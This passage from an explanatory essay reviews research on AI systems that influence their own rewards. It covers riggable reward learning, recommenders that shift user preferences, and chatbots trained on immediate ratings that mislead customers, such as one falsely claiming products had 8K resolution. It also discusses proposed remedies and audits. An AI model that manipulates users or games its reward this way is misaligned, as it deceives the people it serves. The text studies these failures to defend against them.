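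Removing the average effect is not enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program earns a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards, so that it is rewarded when the other side wins. Each reward still has a 50 percent chance of applying, so the process is not riggable, but a program that makes the swap will earn its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

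Armstrong and colleagues therefore prefer an *uninfluenceable* learning process, in which the reward depends only on facts that the learner cannot alter. They show how to convert any learning process into an uninfluenceable one. For example, a designer could tell a system to maximise whatever reward someone would have written in an envelope an hour from now if nobody had switched the system on. The system can still put its own message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from doing so about what the person would have written.

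For Alice, the envelope would contain what she would have said about her diet if she had never used the assistant. The assistant could not change that answer with a well-timed question or soothing talk. But nobody can observe the answer, and if an honest conversation with the assistant changed her mind, her new view would not count. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers would therefore have to settle many details in advance, even what counts as asking, and could not easily correct mistakes later.

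### Recommendations that hold preferences in place

Another approach leaves the user's responses alone and chooses content whose effects on her cancel out. In Dean and Morgenstern (2022), *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, a user's preferences are an arrow p of length 1, and each item is an arrow q of the same length. Her liking for an item is p·q, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way and negative if they point in broadly opposite directions. After she sees an item, her preferences turn to point along

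p + η(p·q)q

where η sets how impressionable she is. She moves towards items she likes and away from items she dislikes.

In this model, a recommender can get high ratings with almost no information about the user. If an item is at 60 degrees to her preferences, her liking for it is only 0.5, but showing it to her 20 times in a row raises that to about 0.97 when η is 0.1. The recommender only has to find something she mildly likes and repeat it. If it does this with everyone, people with different tastes converge on the nearest available item, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse.

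Another goal is to keep a user's preferences close to where they began. Always showing the item nearest to her taste fails, because her preferences drift towards it. Mixing items at random can work. If two items lie 30 degrees to either side of her preferences and the recommender shows each half the time, the pulls on her preferences cancel on average. Her liking for each item is then about 0.87 (the cosine of 30 degrees), a little less than it would become for a single item shown repeatedly.

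For larger collections, Dean and Morgenstern prove that a user's preferences will very probably settle in the direction in which the mix of recommendations pulls hardest, provided that they start reasonably close to it. This direction is the dominant eigenvector of Σαᵢqᵢqᵢᵀ, where qᵢ is the vector representing item i and αᵢ is the share of recommendations that go to that item. The recommender chooses the shares so that this direction matches the user's original preferences.

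The available items have to be suitable. If the two items in the example were 60 degrees to either side of her initial taste, the strongest pull would be at right angles to it, and the same half-and-half mixture would move her away from it. The proof also requires η to shrink over time, as if people became less impressionable. If η is constant, each new item keeps moving her preferences, and they never quite settle.

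The recommender must also know the user's original preferences, but it can learn them only by showing her items, which changes them. Dean and Morgenstern show that her reactions to a varied enough set of items are enough to determine her original preferences if those reactions are free of noise. They leave a practical method for noisy reactions to later work. The model also assumes that people never get bored and that only recommendations change their preferences. If a user's preferences would have changed without the recommender, keeping them the same is also a form of influence.

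### Users who stop clicking

Users can also protect themselves by clicking less. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a user whose opinion lies between −1 and 1. Her next opinion is a weighted average of her original opinion, the current opinions around her and, if she clicks on the recommendation, the slant of the content. A *reactive* user monitors her opinion and divides her chance of clicking by a fixed number each time it moves too far from where it started.

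For example, suppose a user has no friends on the platform and an original opinion of 0, and her feed always recommends content at 1. The weights are 0.5 for her original opinion, 0.2 for her current one and 0.3 for the content. If she clicks every time, her opinion settles at 0.375. If she tolerates a drift of only 0.2, she will keep reducing her clicks and her opinion will eventually return to 0.

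Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that, when constant clicking would push such a user past her limit, her chance of clicking almost surely falls to zero. She protects her opinion by giving up the feed, but if she has friends who click on everything, it still reaches her through them. Whether she is better off depends on how much she values the content compared with keeping her original opinion.

The user withdraws completely partly because the model lets her chance of clicking fall but never recover, and because the feed in the proof never changes its recommendations. A feed trained on long-term clicks might get more of them by keeping her within her limit, so large shifts could lose clicks when users are watchful. But users would have to remember what they used to think and notice the change. The gullible users whom the chatbots of Williams and colleagues learned to single out would probably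 not notice.

### Rating advice after its consequences

For chatbots, one remedy is to change when people give feedback. A customer who rates shopping advice on the spot is rating her expectations, which the chatbot has just shaped. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, show evaluators how the purchase turned out before asking for a rating. To avoid waiting for real purchases, they use a language model to simulate what the customer decides and what happens next. The simulation does not have to be perfect, because its outcomes depend on what she buys and not on what the chatbot told her about it. A false promise therefore brings a bad rating once she acts on it.

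In the main experiment, a chatbot answered questions about three products whose features the customer could not see. The customer could buy one or none. Buying nothing scored 0, buying a product that did not meet her requirement scored −1, and buying one that did scored up to 1, depending on the price. When Liang and colleagues trained a chatbot on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while this score fell below zero. In one case, the chatbot told a customer that two of the products had 8K resolution, when none of the three did. When they used ratings given in hindsight instead, both satisfaction and the score rose.

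They then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people. Each person received a requirement, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy and gave a rating. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement, and could return it. Everyone gave a second rating.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
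| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome, although one left its users worse off than if they had bought nothing. No other design described here has comparable evidence from real people.

The human participants only tested the finished chatbots, which used replies prepared in advance. A language model had supplied all the training ratings. Participants who bought nothing learned nothing further, so this form of hindsight would not reveal a chatbot that, like the booking assistant, talked customers out of good purchases. Liang and colleagues also simulated a fuller version in which the evaluator saw all the relevant information.

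More importantly, the experimenters assigned each person's requirement, so the chatbot could mislead people about a product but could not change what they wanted. Hindsight helps against false beliefs because events eventually contradict them, but it does not help when the advice has changed the standard by which the user judges the outcome, as happened to Alice and Bob. Collecting ratings from real customers months later would also lengthen the optimization horizon, which could reward the chatbot for causing such changes.

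### What outsiders can check

Most of these designs change how a company trains its system, which outsiders cannot see. The rewards that engineers at YouTube, Pinterest and Kuaishou described in their papers included no penalty for changing viewers' preferences or behaviour. Outsiders can test a released chatbot for flattery, as OpenAI has promised to do before each release, but they cannot see how much weight its training gave to users' ratings. They also cannot read the private conversations behind Anthropic's figures on Claude.

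Outsiders can measure some of the results, however. Researchers could ask volunteers to use a commercial chatbot for real decisions, then rate it immediately and again once they know how those decisions turned out. A large drop in ratings would suggest that the chatbot had been raising false hopes, whatever its training rewarded. To study a feed, researchers could use a browser extension to shuffle the posts shown to half the volunteers, and regularly survey both groups about what they want. This would approximate Carroll and colleagues' simulated comparison with random recommendations, although the extension could reorder only the posts that the platform had already selected.

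To find out whether a feed learned during training to change its users, an auditor would need to know what the company rewards the feed for and over what period. A company that claimed to limit its influence on users would have to state the baseline it measures change from and how large a shift it allows, because an auditor cannot measure whether it has kept a general promise to respect users' autonomy.
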